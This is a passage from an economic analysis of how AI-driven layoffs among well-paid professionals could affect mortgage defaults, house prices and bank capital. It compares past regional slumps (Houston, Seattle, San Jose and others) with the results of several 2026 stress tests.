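Foreclosures clustered in south-eastern Queens and central Brooklyn, where subprime lenders had been most active, and Manhattan had few. Default data do not show occupations, but this pattern suggests that most defaulters did not work on Wall Street. Few banks that mainly served local customers failed. Lehman Brothers failed, and the federal government rescued several other Wall Street firms. The rescues were a large part of why the industry's profits recovered so quickly in 2009, and the government would have no similar reason to rescue the employers of programmers displaced by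 AI. New York City regained its lost jobs by 2012, but the securities industry did not regain its own until the early 2020s.

### The oil price fall of 2014–16

Alberta, the centre of Canada's oil industry, offers a more recent comparison with Houston. Oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016. Alberta lost between 2% and 3% of its jobs, and its unemployment rate doubled to 9%. Calgary's house prices had fallen about 5% by the end of 2016 and about 10% by 2020. The share of Alberta mortgages at least 90 days late rose from about 0.3% to 0.5%, and no significant lender failed.

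Alberta also provides evidence on strategic default, because provincial law generally stops lenders from pursuing borrowers for a shortfall on an uninsured mortgage. Few borrowers seem to have chosen to default, though most did not owe much more than their homes were worth.

In Houston, energy companies and their suppliers cut tens of thousands of jobs, but hospitals, petrochemical plants and other employers added enough to keep total employment about level. Anderson and Kogler, of the mortgage analytics firm RiskSpan, say home prices fell 5% to 15% in Houston, Oklahoma City and Calgary, but they give no source or separate figures for each city. That range fits Calgary, but the federal house price index for Houston kept rising, though more slowly.

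### The cases side by side

The mortgage rates in the table are annual averages for new long-term fixed loans, or for five-year loans in Alberta.

| Case | Jobs lost | House prices | Mortgage defaults | Lender failures | Recovery | Mortgage rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, 1969–71 | 70,000 (12.5%) in 2 years | Flat or falling; no index | No default rate; FHA-owned homes rose from 327 to 5,600 | None of note | Prices by 1973–74; jobs around 1976 | About 8%, little changed |
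| Houston, 1982–87 | 212,000 (13.4%) in 5 years | Down 22% | 30,000 foreclosures a year at the peak | 425 Texas banks in the 1980s; most savings and loans | Jobs by 1990; prices after 1991 | 16.0% to 10.2% |
| Los Angeles, 1990–94 | 489,600 (11.9%) in 3 years | Median down 25% | No local rate; state foreclosures peaked in 1996 | Mostly small or new banks | Prices around 2000; jobs later | 10.1% to 7.3% (1993) |
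| San Jose, 2001–03 | About 200,000 (nearly 20%) in 3 years | Down less than 10% | No local rate; small rise in default notices | One national card lender | Prices by 2004; jobs around 2015 | 8.1% (2000) to 5.8% |
| New York, from 2008 | About 28,000 in securities (15%); 4% citywide | Down about 25% from 2006 | Mostly in subprime areas; none by occupation | Lehman; few local banks | City jobs by 2012; securities jobs early 2020s | 6.0% to 3.7% (2012) |
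| Alberta, 2014–16 | 2% to 3% | Calgary down 5%, later 10% | 90-day rate up from 0.3% to 0.5% | None of note | Jobs by about 2018; prices after 2020 | Near 3%, slightly lower |
| Houston, 2014–16 | Total about level | Rose more slowly | No clear rise | None of note | No overall slump | Near 4%, little changed |

The size of a city's job losses was a poor predictor of how far its house prices fell. San Jose lost the largest share of its jobs, but its prices fell much less than those in Houston or Los Angeles. The speed of the losses did not decide the outcome either, since Houston lost jobs more slowly than Seattle or San Jose. Houston's slump lasted longer, though, and few households have enough savings to last five years.

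In the cases with good enough records to tell, foreclosures peaked years after the first job losses, about five years later in Houston and nearly six in California. Loans can therefore look healthy long after job losses begin.

### How much falling interest rates explain

The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1% between January 2001 and June 2003. The average 30-year mortgage rate fell from 8.1% in 2000 to 5.8% in 2003. On a $600,000 loan like the product manager's, that drop would have lowered the monthly payment from about $4,420 to $3,530. A buyer who could afford the higher payment could now borrow 25% more. So although fewer people in the Bay Area had jobs, those who did could keep paying high prices.

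The fall in rents allows a rough estimate of the effect of lower interest rates on house prices. If prices had followed San Jose rents, they would have fallen by 30%. But a given rent justifies a higher price when borrowing is cheaper. Adjusting for the 25% gain in borrowing power gives 0.70 × 1.25 = 0.875, a fall of about 12%, close to what the indexes show. By this estimate, lower rates offset more than half of the price fall implied by rents. The true share may be smaller, because rents had soared during the boom and buyers may never have expected them to stay that high.

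However, prices in Houston and Los Angeles fell by more than a fifth despite lower rates. In Houston, the fall from 16.0% to 10.2% in theory let a buyer borrow about 51% more for the same payment. In Los Angeles, the gain was about 29% by 1993. Both gains were larger than in the Bay Area. Inflation was also falling in the 1980s, so the real interest rate in Houston fell by less than the nominal rate.

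Falling rates probably support prices only where enough people still have incomes and want to buy. Seattle had a smaller shock than the Bay Area at the same time. Boeing laid off an estimated 20,000 people in the region from autumn 2001, and unemployment averaged 6.5% in 2002, according to HUD's *Regional Activity*. Seattle house prices still kept rising.

The same rate cut would help less now. In 2001 most homeowners had mortgages at 7% or more, and millions who still had jobs refinanced and spent the savings. By late 2026 many homeowners had mortgage rates too low to make refinancing worthwhile. Lower rates would still help buyers, which would support home prices.

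### Building, moving and other employers

Overbuilding made Houston's slump worse. Across Texas and four neighbouring states, local governments approved about 212,000 new homes in 1981 and 425,000 in 1983, when oil prices were already falling. Tax breaks and newly deregulated savings and loans kept construction funded. When people left, Houston had far more homes than it needed. The Bay Area had built few homes during its boom because land was scarce and planning rules were tight. Its empty space was mostly in offices and rental flats, whose owners took the losses.

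Small down payments mattered too. The homes the FHA took over in Seattle and the foreclosures in New York were mainly in cheaper neighbourhoods, where buyers had less equity. High prices before the shock were less dangerous by themselves. The FDIC counted 54 local booms before 1998, defined as price rises of at least 30% after inflation within three years, and only nine ended in a bust. Every city that had a bust had suffered an economic shock that eliminated jobs and affected its population. But the study starts from price falls, so it can't show how often large job losses leave prices almost unchanged, as they did in the Bay Area.

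According to the FDIC, people moving away was perhaps the most harmful influence on housing in the oil cities. Casper, Wyoming, lost almost 7% of its residents in 1987. Houston's population was still growing when its recovery began, but only because births exceeded deaths by more than the number of people leaving, according to Texas Monthly's *How Houston Beat the Bust*. Many people also left Silicon Valley after 2001, but new immigrants and births kept its population roughly level.

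It also mattered whether laid-off workers could find other work nearby. Bay Area programmers could work for the technology firms that survived, and Google and others were soon hiring. Many engineers laid off by Boeing stayed in Seattle, according to MyNorthwest, and the company rehired some from 1972. Aerospace engineers in Los Angeles had specialised in meeting one customer's requirements, and their employers struggled to find other buyers, according to the FDIC history. San Jose's defence firms were smaller and more used to competing, and the area lost only 4.1% of its jobs in the early 1990s, according to the San Francisco Fed (1994).

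The dot-com bust destroyed companies, but other employers still needed programmers and soon needed more of them. An engineer displaced by AI might have to leave the occupation, as a Houston oil driller might have had to in 1987.

### What a handful of cases can show

Seven rows are too few to separate the causes statistically. Houston had the most overbuilding, the longest slump and the weakest lenders, so the list can't show which did the most harm. Similarly, the Bay Area had falling interest rates, scarce housing and owners with large equity at the same time.

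Lists of past collapses also tend to include the cases people remember and usually leave out cities where a big employer shrank and little else happened. This makes large job losses look more dangerous to housing than they usually are. Seattle, for example, owes part of its reputation to a billboard that asked the last person leaving the city to turn out the lights. Two estate agents put it up as a joke because they thought the local market was doing better than the national press suggested.

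Strong job markets elsewhere in the country create a bias in the other direction. In early 1987, when unemployment in Houston was 9%, it was 3.3% in Boston, 3.4% in Washington and 3.7% in San Francisco. The Dallas Fed thought those tight job markets had sped Houston's recovery, because unemployed Houstonians could find work elsewhere and employers short of staff could expand in Houston. New York had no such help in 2008 and depended on a federal rescue. Because AI exposure is spread fairly evenly across large cities, professionals displaced by AI might also find few openings elsewhere.

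## Stress tests of banks and mortgage portfolios

No past slump shows what lenders would lose if AI displaced large numbers of professionals in many cities at once. A stress test can estimate those losses by assuming that the displacement happens. Bank supervisors run stress tests every year for an ordinary deep recession, and in 2026 two teams of researchers ran them for AI displacement.

### The Federal Reserve's imaginary recession

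The 2026 test covered 32 large banks. In the scenario that the Federal Reserve (2026) used, unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10%, and short-term interest rates fall almost to zero. The recession in Citrini's memo has nearly the same unemployment rate but is milder in other ways:

| | Fed scenario | Citrini's memo |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 10.2% |
| House prices | Down 30% nationally | Down 8% to 11% over a year in three cities |
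| Share prices | Down 58% | Down 38% |

The memo stops in June 2028, when its narrator fears worse to come, so the gap in house prices could have narrowed later.

Fed economists estimate losses by running the scenario and the banks' reported loan data through statistical models. For a mortgage, the models estimate the probability of default, which rises with unemployment, and the loss given default, which rises as house prices fall. The Fed adds up the projected losses over nine quarters and divides them by the average balance to get a loss rate. The table gives the rates in the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026), with the range among banks that hold each type of loan.

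| Loan | Losses over nine quarters | Loss rate | Range across banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | $22.5 billion | 1.5% | 0.9% to 2.8% |
| Second mortgages and home-equity lines | $5.5 billion | 3.2% | 0.8% to 6.9% |
| Credit cards | $203 billion | 17.1% | 9.5% to 22.7% |
| Other consumer loans, including car and student loans | $54.1 billion | 7.3% | 0.6% to 22.1% |
| All loans, including business loans | $624.9 billion | 6.9% | 0.7% to 20.7% |

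A 1.5% loss on mortgages could mean that 5% of borrowers default and the bank loses 30% of each defaulted balance. The lender would lose 30% of the product manager's loan after a 30% fall in prices.

In the stress test, large banks lose nine times as many dollars on cards as on first mortgages, even though house prices fall by 30%. This is because card debt is unsecured and these banks hold only a small part of the country's mortgages. If the $22.5 billion they lose on first mortgages is 1.5% of the balance, they hold about $1.5 trillion, or a ninth of what Americans owe on mortgages. The same calculation for cards gives about $1.2 trillion, most of the national total. Professionals' card debt is therefore a bigger problem for large banks than professionals' mortgages.

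Banks cover losses from their income first and then from capital. The usual measure of capital is the common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio, which is roughly shareholders' money divided by the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. In the test, the 32 banks earn $719 billion before losses and lose $708 billion on loans, trading and other items. Their combined CET1 ratio falls from 12.8% to 11.2% in the first year, then recovers to 12.7%. The legal minimum is 4.5%, plus required buffers. The weakest result is 6.7%, for First Citizens, whose projected loss rates on business and commercial property loans are well above average.

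These results will not change how much capital any bank has to hold, because the Fed's board voted in February to keep the existing requirements until 2027 while it considers public comments on its models.

### Whose unemployment?

The scenario has 28 variables, according to the OCC, another federal bank regulator. Only one, the unemployment rate, measures how many people are out of work, and it does not break them down by former occupation.

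The Fed's stress-test models rely on past recessions, in which graduates lost far fewer jobs than other workers. When American unemployment reached 10% in October 2009, the rate for graduates aged 25 and over was only about 5%. A model fitted to those years will associate 10% unemployment with modest financial trouble among professionals. In an AI recession with the same headline rate, graduates could make up a much larger share of the unemployed.

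Suppose unemployment rises by 5.5 points in a region with 100,000 workers, so 5,500 people lose their jobs. In an ordinary recession, perhaps a fifth of them have mortgages, averaging $200,000, for a total of $220 million. If the same number of job losses fell mainly on professionals, half might have mortgages, averaging $400,000, for a total of $1.1 billion. The debt at risk would be five times as large at the same unemployment rate. Professionals' savings would offset some of the difference, at least for a while.

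American Express has the lowest projected card loss rate of any bank in the Fed's stress test, at 9.5%. Its customers tend to be well paid and to have high credit scores. Capital One, which lends to a broader range of people, has a projected rate of 21.8%. This ranking makes sense for the kind of recession the Fed has in mind. If AI displaced lawyers and product managers first, the gap between the two banks would probably shrink, but nothing in the Fed's scenario would cause that.

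The unemployment rate, the Fed's main job-market variable, also does not reflect pay cuts, so a million professionals could go from earning $180,000 to $70,000 without changing it. The scenario includes disposable income, but only as a national total, so higher profits could offset the fall in pay.

Another weakness is that the test covers only 27 months. In the earlier example, the product manager and her partner had enough money for about a year after her layoff. If she lost her job in month 10, they would run out of cash around month 22 and be 90 days behind around month 25. A foreclosure sale would come well after the test ended. The Fed partly accounts for this by requiring banks to set aside money for losses they expect later, but the amount for this couple would still depend on models whose inputs show a borrower with a high credit score and no missed payments.

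The assumed fall in interest rates may also be too generous. In the scenario, short-term rates drop by 3.6 percentage points and ten-year rates by 1.8, much as they would in a normal recession. Cheaper borrowing supported house prices in San Jose after 2001, but an AI slump could come while companies were still borrowing heavily to build data centres. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that AI investment may already be pushing up real interest rates around the world. If that continued during a wave of layoffs, central banks would have less room to help borrowers by cutting rates.

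The Fed's scenario could be severe enough overall and still be wrong about which banks and borrowers are in danger. Its 30% national fall in house prices is extreme and would damage lenders regardless of who lost their jobs.

### Household analysis in Britain

British supervisors look more directly at household budgets. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) finds that households were spending 7.5% of their after-tax income on mortgage payments at the end of 2025. Bank staff project that this share would rise to a little above 8% by the end of 2028 if energy prices and interest rates stayed high, which is still well below earlier peaks.

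Such averages hide households in difficulty, so the Bank also counts those that spend more than 70% of their income after tax and essentials on debt repayments. They made up 1.6% of households in early 2026, and the scenario raises that to 1.8%, about half the share just before the 2008 crisis. Mortgage arrears were also low, with only 0.9% of mortgages behind by more than 2.5% of the balance.

The 70% test would work well for displaced professionals if the Bank applied it to a fall in their pay. For example, a manager in London who earns £90,000 takes home about £5,230 a month. Her £400,000 mortgage, over 30 years at 4.92% (the average July rate for a two-year fix with a 25% deposit), costs about £2,130 a month. If her essentials cost £1,500, the mortgage takes 57% of what is left. A 16% pay cut would raise that share to 70%. A 40% cut would leave her less than £2,000 after essentials, too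 little to make the payment.

The Bank's scenario raises the cost of energy and credit, which hurts poorer households most, but it does not cut anyone's salary like that. The Bank says the risk to the financial system is limited because the poorest fifth hold only 3% of mortgage debt and 8% of consumer credit. By the same reasoning, a shock to the best-paid fifth would be much more dangerous, because they hold a far larger share of the debt.

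Higher rates are also reducing the financial slack households had in July. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Projects Higher Payments for 6.5 Million Owner-Occupier Mortgages* (2026) reports the Bank's November projection that payments will rise on about 6.5 million of Britain's 9 million owner-occupier mortgages by the end of 2029. The typical increase is about £100 a month, but for about 400,000 mortgages it could exceed £500. Borrowers with increases that large would be less able to absorb a pay cut.

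The AI scenario in the July report assumes that AI disappoints investors. American share prices fall by 45% over six quarters, companies' borrowing costs rise by 3.5 percentage points, and British output drops by 2.2%. Bank staff judged that the damage would be smaller than in the recessions they had already tested. The BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* reports that British banks withstood a doubling of unemployment, a plunge in house prices and a 5% fall in output in the most recent full test. Major British banks had a CET1 ratio of 14.2% in early 2026, which is a strong starting position.

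In Citrini's memo, AI works so well that companies stop needing their staff. If the technology disappointed instead, most of those people would keep their jobs, at least outside the AI industry. Job losses and investor losses could still happen together if AI were good enough to displace professionals but investors had paid too much for the companies that make it.

### A French test, one borrower at a time

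In *The Safe-Tail Paradox* (2026), Christophe Hurlin of the University of Orléans and Christophe Pérignon of the business school HEC Paris built a test around the borrower's occupation. They argue that AI exposure is highest among people with the traits that credit models reward, such as steady jobs and high incomes. If AI displaces some of these people and holds down the pay of others, the added risk is concentrated in the loans that banks consider safest and hold the least capital against.

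Hurlin and Pérignon applied their test to a portfolio of invented borrowers with the overall characteristics of the French mortgage market. As AI adoption intensified, capital requirements rose six times more for the safest class of loans than for the riskiest.

The reason lies partly in the formula that large European banks use to calculate capital for mortgages. International regulators on the Basel Committee wrote it, and it gives the capital a bank needs, K, as a share of the loan:

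K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD]

N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. R measures how strongly borrowers' finances move together, and regulators fix it at 0.15 for all home mortgages. The whole N(...) term is the share of loans that would default in a year bad enough to be expected only once in a thousand years. The formula subtracts the PD because the bank is supposed to cover ordinary losses from the interest it charges.

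For a very safe loan with a PD of 0.2%, the bad-year default rate, N(...), is 3.4%. Subtracting the PD and multiplying by an LGD of 20% gives a capital requirement of 0.64% of the loan. If the PD doubles to 0.4%, the bad-year default rate rises to 5.7% and the requirement to 1.06%. On a $600,000 loan like the product manager's, the bank would need about $6,400 of capital instead of $3,900.

The table repeats the calculation for a risky loan, with the same LGD.

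| Loan | PD | Capital before | Capital after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, PD up by 0.2 points | 0.2% to 0.4% | 0.64% | 1.06% | 0.42 points (66%) |
| Risky, PD up by 0.2 points | 5.0% to 5.2% | 5.27% | 5.38% | 0.11 points (2%) |
| Risky, PD doubled | 5% to 10% | 5.27% | 7.27% | 2.00 points (38%) |

The same small rise in PD adds almost four times as much capital to the safe loan as to the risky one, because the curve is steepest where PDs are lowest. Even if both borrowers' PDs double, capital rises by a larger percentage on the safe loan. Any assumption that AI harms safe borrowers more than risky ones would add to this difference. The exact multiple depends on how far the test raises each borrower's PD, so the sixfold result is much less certain than the direction of the effect.

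The multiple also compares increases in required capital, and the safe loan's requirement starts very low. Even after its PD doubles, the safe loan needs only a fifth of the capital that the risky loan needed at the start. A bank whose safest mortgages became twice as risky would have a real planning problem, but it would not necessarily be short of capital.

The test has several other limits. Its borrowers are synthetic, so it can't show how often displaced French professionals default, and no data on that exist yet. If AI raised the incomes of half the exposed borrowers, a test that treated exposure as a danger would overstate the risk. French borrowers are also fairly well protected, because rules generally limit payments on new mortgages to 35% of income and unemployment benefits replace far more of a high salary than American ones do.

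The formula probably understates the risk that professional borrowers will default together. It fixes R at 0.15, which gives two software engineers in the same city the same default correlation as a nurse and a plumber. If AI raised the correlation among a bank's professional borrowers to 0.30, the capital requirement for the safe loan would be 1.52%, even with its PD still at 0.2%. That increase is larger than the one from doubling the PD. Regulators would have to change R to capture this risk, because better estimates of PD would not.

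Hurlin and Pérignon also made their case to bankers in the trade magazine The Banker. They want banks to include the AI exposure of borrowers' occupations in credit assessments, according to HEC Paris' *How AI creates blind spots in stress tests*. European lenders already know an applicant's job when they approve a mortgage, but keeping that information up to date for 20 or 25 years would be harder because borrowers who change jobs have no reason to tell the bank.

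The Fed's test instead uses the American standardised approach, which has long given most sound first mortgages a flat 50% risk weight. At the basic 8% capital requirement, a bank must hold 4% of the loan, or $24,000 for the product manager's mortgage. This is several times what the Basel formula requires for a very safe borrower, so American banks start with more protection on these loans. The requirement also doesn't rise with her PD unless she falls seriously behind.

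### Moving the 2008 shock to AI cities

Anderson and Kogler of RiskSpan, an analytics firm that sells mortgage models to investors, took a cruder approach with real loans. They used about 500,000 non-QM mortgages, worth $196 billion, that investors owned through 810 bond deals in April 2026. The records on borrowers' occupations were too patchy to use, so they relied on the location of each property.

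One stress test takes the national rise in unemployment and fall in house prices from the 2008 crisis and redistributes both across metropolitan areas in proportion to their Brookings scores for AI exposure. Washington, Boston, San Francisco and Seattle are among the hardest hit in this scenario. They had more moderate losses in 2008, when the worst damage was in places such as Las Vegas, Phoenix and inland southern California.

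Finally, they ran every loan through RiskSpan's credit model twice, once with normal conditions and once with the shock. The projected defaults and losses, over the life of the loans, were:

| | Normal conditions | AI shock |
|---|---|---|
| Loans that default | 3.6% | 7.4% |
| Loss as a share of all balances | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| Implied loss per default | about 14% | about 30% |
| Loss in dollars | about $1 billion | about $4.3 billion |

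Defaults doubled, and so did the loss on each default, which is why total losses more than quadrupled.

Losses depended heavily on how much equity borrowers had. Among borrowers who owed more than 80% of the home's value, the default rate rose from 6.0% to 12.6%, and losses increased by more than three percentage points. Among those who owed 40% or less, the default rate rose from 1.0% to 2.2%, and losses increased by 0.16 points. The first group held less than 5% of balances, and roughly half of all balances were on loans below 60% of the home's value. If lenders had accepted small down payments as readily as they did in the mid-2000s, the same shock would have cost investors far more.

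The size of the shock is an assumption. Anderson and Kogler chose 2008 because it was a known reference point, and they say they did not try to forecast how many jobs AI would eliminate. A shock half as large would have produced much smaller losses. They also acknowledge that the results have a geographical pattern "by construction", because they put the largest shocks in the exposed cities. Defaults rose by more than 8 points in Washington, San Francisco, Boston and Seattle, and by 2.6 points in Riverside, California, but this difference is not evidence that AI will hurt San Francisco more than Riverside.

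The gap in defaults between those cities is also much wider than the gap in exposure. Just under 30% of Riverside's workers have exposed jobs, compared with 42.8% in Santa Clara County, one of the highest figures in the country. The mix of loans in each city, or the way the researchers scaled the shock, must account for some of the difference in defaults.

Non-QM borrowers are an odd group for studying displaced professionals. Many are self-employed, and many others are landlords whose loans depend on rent, so layoffs would affect them mainly through their clients and tenants. The credit model was also not specific to non-QM loans. RiskSpan was preparing one that was, and said the results might change.

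The test's most useful finding for investors may be that defaults did not rise by noticeably more percentage points in bond deals with high AI exposure, because each deal contains loans from many cities. An investor who buys whole loans, or a small bank that lends in one city, does not automatically get that diversification.

### A rough calculation of bank losses

A simpler calculation makes the assumptions easier to see. The share of mortgage balances that lenders would lose is

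share displaced × share of those who default × LGD

If AI displaces 10% of mortgage borrowers, 15% of those displaced default, and lenders lose 20% of each defaulted balance, the loss is 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20, or 0.3% of all balances. The 15% default rate is somewhat higher than the one in ten that household surveys found among unemployed borrowers after 2008. The 20% loss matches what the lender would lose on the product manager's mortgage if house prices fell by 20%.

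If 25% default and the loss given default (LGD) is 40%, the loss is 1% of balances. Both assumptions are harsh. Even the worst group in the surveys had a default rate of just under 20%, and house prices would have to fall by 40% to produce that LGD on a loan like hers.

| | Milder case | Harsher case |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers displaced | 10% | 10% |
| Of those, share who default | 15% | 25% |
| LGD | 20% | 40% |
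| Loss, share of all balances | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| On the 32 banks' $1.5 trillion | $4.5 billion | $15 billion |
| On all $13.4 trillion of US mortgages | $40 billion | $134 billion |

The 32 banks had about $1.6 trillion of CET1 capital at the end of 2025. Even in the harsher case, mortgage losses of $15 billion would use up less than 1% of it and lower their CET1 ratio by about 0.1 percentage points. Mortgage losses are larger in the Fed's scenario, at $22.5 billion.

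For banks' mortgage losses to reach the 1.5% in the Fed's test, AI would have to displace half of all borrowers under the milder default rate and loss given default, or 15% under the harsher ones.

These figures use the average balance for displaced borrowers, but professionals owe more. If the displaced 10% held 15% of the balances, losses would be 50% larger, and the harsher case would match the Fed's 1.5%. The calculation also leaves out other borrowers who would default if house prices fell by 40%.

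Cards would cost the banks more than mortgages. If 30% of the displaced borrowers defaulted on their cards, owing the same as other customers, and the banks lost 90% of what they owed, the loss would be 2.7% of card balances, or about $32 billion. If those borrowers doubled their balances before they stopped paying, it would be about $64 billion. This would come on top of ordinary card losses, which run at about 4% of balances a year. The $64 billion and the harsher mortgage figure add up to about $79 billion, or 0.6 points of the CET1 ratio. If the banks earned as much as in the Fed's test, they would have roughly $719 billion of income to cover it. Household debt alone would therefore be very unlikely to bring down the largest American banks, even with assumptions near the top of the plausible range.

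Banks could also lose money on business loans. The Chicago Fed's *Tail Risk for Banks Posed by Investments in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimates that large banks had committed $191 billion to software companies by late 2025, including about $50 billion to companies with very weak credit ratings. A software company that lost its customers to AI would lay off staff and might also default on its loans, so a bank in Seattle or San Jose could lose money on the company and its employees at the same time. The paper examines a different risk, a loss of funding for AI. It estimates that large banks' loans to software, energy and semiconductor firms average 9% of their core capital, or about 25% including undrawn credit lines.

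Smaller banks are a greater concern, because the Fed's test leaves out those with less than $100 billion of assets, and some of them lend mostly in one area. A hypothetical bank might have $6 billion of mortgages in one exposed city and $900 million of capital. If AI displaced 25% of its borrowers, and the harsher default rate and LGD applied, the bank would lose $150 million, or 2.5% of its mortgage balance. That is a sixth of its capital, before any losses on the kind of commercial property loans that caused many banks in Texas and California to fail.

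Most of the mortgage loss would fall outside the banks. If agency loans took a proportionate share, about two-thirds, of the $134 billion, Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the government programmes would lose around $89 billion. Fannie and Freddie together had a net worth of more than $170 billion at the end of 2025, so they could survive the loss, but it would wipe out several years of profits. In practice they would lose less than their share, because many of the professionals with the largest mortgages have jumbo loans.

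### What central bankers say about borrowers' jobs

Central banks wrote a great deal about AI in late 2026, but much less about its effect on borrowers' incomes. *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026), which Federal Reserve governor Barr delivered in Milan on 16 November, was his fourth speech devoted entirely to AI in a year. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) covers trading programs that behave like a herd, cyberattacks, and AI agents that could speed up a bank run by moving customers' money. The article mentions borrowers only because AI might reinforce biases in lending decisions.

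About 87% of the contacts the Fed surveyed for its November financial stability report named AI as a risk to the financial system. They mentioned cyberattacks, the complicated financing of AI companies, and the chance that disappointing AI earnings would pull down share prices.

Barr said separately on 29 September that AI had not yet had a material effect on the labour market, but that governments and businesses should prepare for one (Campbell, 2026, *Barr*, American Banker). His view of the labour market fits the payroll evidence for established workers. Preparation by bank supervisors would presumably include a scenario with layoffs among high earners, which the Fed's 2026 test lacked.

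The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* for November 2026 includes a special feature on the financial effects of AI adoption, both in the financial industry and in the wider economy. In the foreword, ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić concentrates on ambitious profit expectations, rising debt at AI companies and cyber threats. He attributes a possible rise in credit risk to disruptions to energy supplies. The section on households links weaker demand for labour with higher energy costs and focuses on the risks to vulnerable households, the group that also concerns the Bank of England.

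The Bank of England comes closest to monitoring the link between AI displacement and household debt. In its July report, it lists labour market developments among the trends its Financial Policy Committee will follow to judge how fast AI is spreading and what that means for financial stability. The Bank could test the link with data it already uses, since its 70% measure needs only a household's income, essential spending and debt payments. Its staff would have to assume a pay cut for particular occupations instead of a higher energy bill for everyone.

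## Forced sales, tighter credit and payment relief

A lender would lose nothing on the product manager's mortgage at today's house prices but $180,000 if prices fell 30%, so its losses depend heavily on what happens to prices. Defaults can push prices down through foreclosures, lower spending and stricter lending. Payment relief can interrupt this process, and the United States has tried it on a large scale twice, after 2008 and in 2020.

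### Foreclosures and nearby prices

Foreclosures and falling house prices cause each other, so a simple comparison of places can't measure either effect. *Foreclosures, House Prices, and the Real Economy* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2015) gets around this by using a difference in state law. In about twenty states, a lender must go to court to foreclose, which is slow and costly. In other states, the lender can sell the home without a judge.

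From 2007 to 2009, lenders in states that let them foreclose without going to court were twice as likely to foreclose on owners who had fallen behind on their mortgages. The foreclosure rate jumped at the borders between states with different rules, even though towns on either side have much the same economy. House prices, home building and consumer spending fell more where foreclosure was easier. "Foreclosures, House Prices, and the Real Economy" estimates that foreclosures accounted for roughly a fifth to a third of the fall in house prices in those years.

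Prices in the states with quick foreclosures later rebounded faster. By 2012 the two groups of states had roughly equal five-year price changes, according to Chicago Booth's *Those quick foreclosures had an economic cost*, though the evidence on the recovery is less conclusive. Quick foreclosures seem to have made the slump deeper without lowering prices for good, but owners who had to sell at the bottom would still have received less for their homes.

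John Campbell, Stefano Giglio and Parag Pathak studied decades of Massachusetts sales and found that foreclosed homes sold for about 27% less than similar ones, partly because owners and banks had let them decay. Each foreclosure also lowered the price of homes within about 80 metres by roughly 1%.

This channel should be weaker for professionals, since most could sell before a lender forecloses. But they could struggle to find a buyer in time if the market is slow, and in October 2026 sales of existing homes fell to their slowest annual pace in more than 16 years, according to ABC News' *Average US 30-year mortgage rate eases to 7.21%* (2026).

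### When buyers and sellers do the same work

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1992 that a company selling assets in distress gets a poor price when the likely buyers are in the same industry, because they are short of cash too. The argument also applies to houses in a neighbourhood where one occupation dominates, although houses have a wider range of buyers than industrial assets such as oil rigs.

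Suppose a neighbourhood has 5,000 owner-occupied homes, of which 250 normally sell in a year. AI displaces a tenth of the software workers who own homes there, and a quarter of the displaced owners sell within the year. Half of the software workers who would have bought a home wait.

| | Software workers are 5% of owners and buyers | Software workers are 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Extra homes for sale | 6 | 50 |
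| Buyers who wait | 6 | 50 |
| Homes for sale | 256 | 300 |
| Buyers | 244 | 200 |

In the second neighbourhood there are three homes for every two buyers, although nobody has defaulted. Sellers would have to cut prices until some withdrew or buyers arrived from elsewhere. These proportions are hypothetical, and no study has measured this effect for AI. Prices mostly held in Washington and San Jose after the job losses there, though cheaper mortgages helped support prices in San Jose.

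Large equity protects lenders in the second neighbourhood but does not stop prices from falling. It may even speed up the fall, because an owner with plenty of equity can afford to accept a low offer.

### Lower house prices, spending and jobs

Falling house prices also affect people who never miss a payment. *Household Balance Sheets, Consumption, and the Economic Slump* (Mian, Rao and Sufi, 2013) compares spending across areas of the United States between 2006 and 2009, when some areas lost far more housing wealth than others. People spent 5 to 7 cents less for each dollar of housing wealth they lost. Where housing losses reduced households' net worth by 10%, spending fell by 6% to 8%.

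In the neighbourhood above, if the 5,000 homes were worth $750,000 each and prices fell by 10%, owners would lose $375 million on paper and spend about $19 million to $26 million less a year. If the 200 displaced households each spent $50,000 less, their total spending would fall by $10 million. The loss of housing wealth would therefore reduce local spending about twice as much as the layoffs.

Some of that spending pays local wages. In a later study, Mian and Sufi found that counties with larger losses of housing wealth lost more jobs in shops, restaurants and other businesses that depend on local customers. Exporting firms in those counties did not hire enough to make up for the lost jobs.

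Economists disagree about how far home equity protects a city from this channel. The 2013 study found that poorer and more indebted areas cut their spending most, which suggests that well-off owners with small mortgages would cut less. Greg Kaplan, Kurt Mitman and Gianluca Violante used other spending data, controlled for the fall in house prices, and found that debt had little separate effect, according to Equitable Growth's *How important was leverage after the U.S. housing bubble burst?*. On their account, owners spend less because their homes have lost value, however much they borrowed, so San Jose's owners would cut back too.

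### Lenders after losses

Banks that have lost money lend less, but borrowers also want less credit in a slump, so it is hard to tell how much of a fall in lending comes from the banks. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich's 2014 study of the financial crisis compared firms that had borrowed from healthier and weaker banks before Lehman Brothers failed. Clients of the weaker banks were less likely to get a new loan, and they cut more jobs. Among the small and medium-sized firms he studied, lost credit explained between a third and a half of the fall in employment in the year after Lehman's failure.

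The same mechanism would require large bank losses. Professionals' household debt is more likely to cause such losses at a small lender in one exposed city than at the biggest banks. In late 2025, banks eased their lending standards again, the Federal Reserve reported.

Lenders could also tighten credit out of fear, before they had any losses. If they lost confidence in software salaries and required 30% down instead of 20%, a buyer with $150,000 saved could afford a $500,000 home instead of a $750,000 one. The households most likely to face this requirement would also be the most likely buyers of displaced engineers' homes.

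### The pandemic pause

American unemployment passed 14% in April 2020, yet the delinquent share of household debt fell from 4.6% at the end of March to 3.2% at the end of the year.

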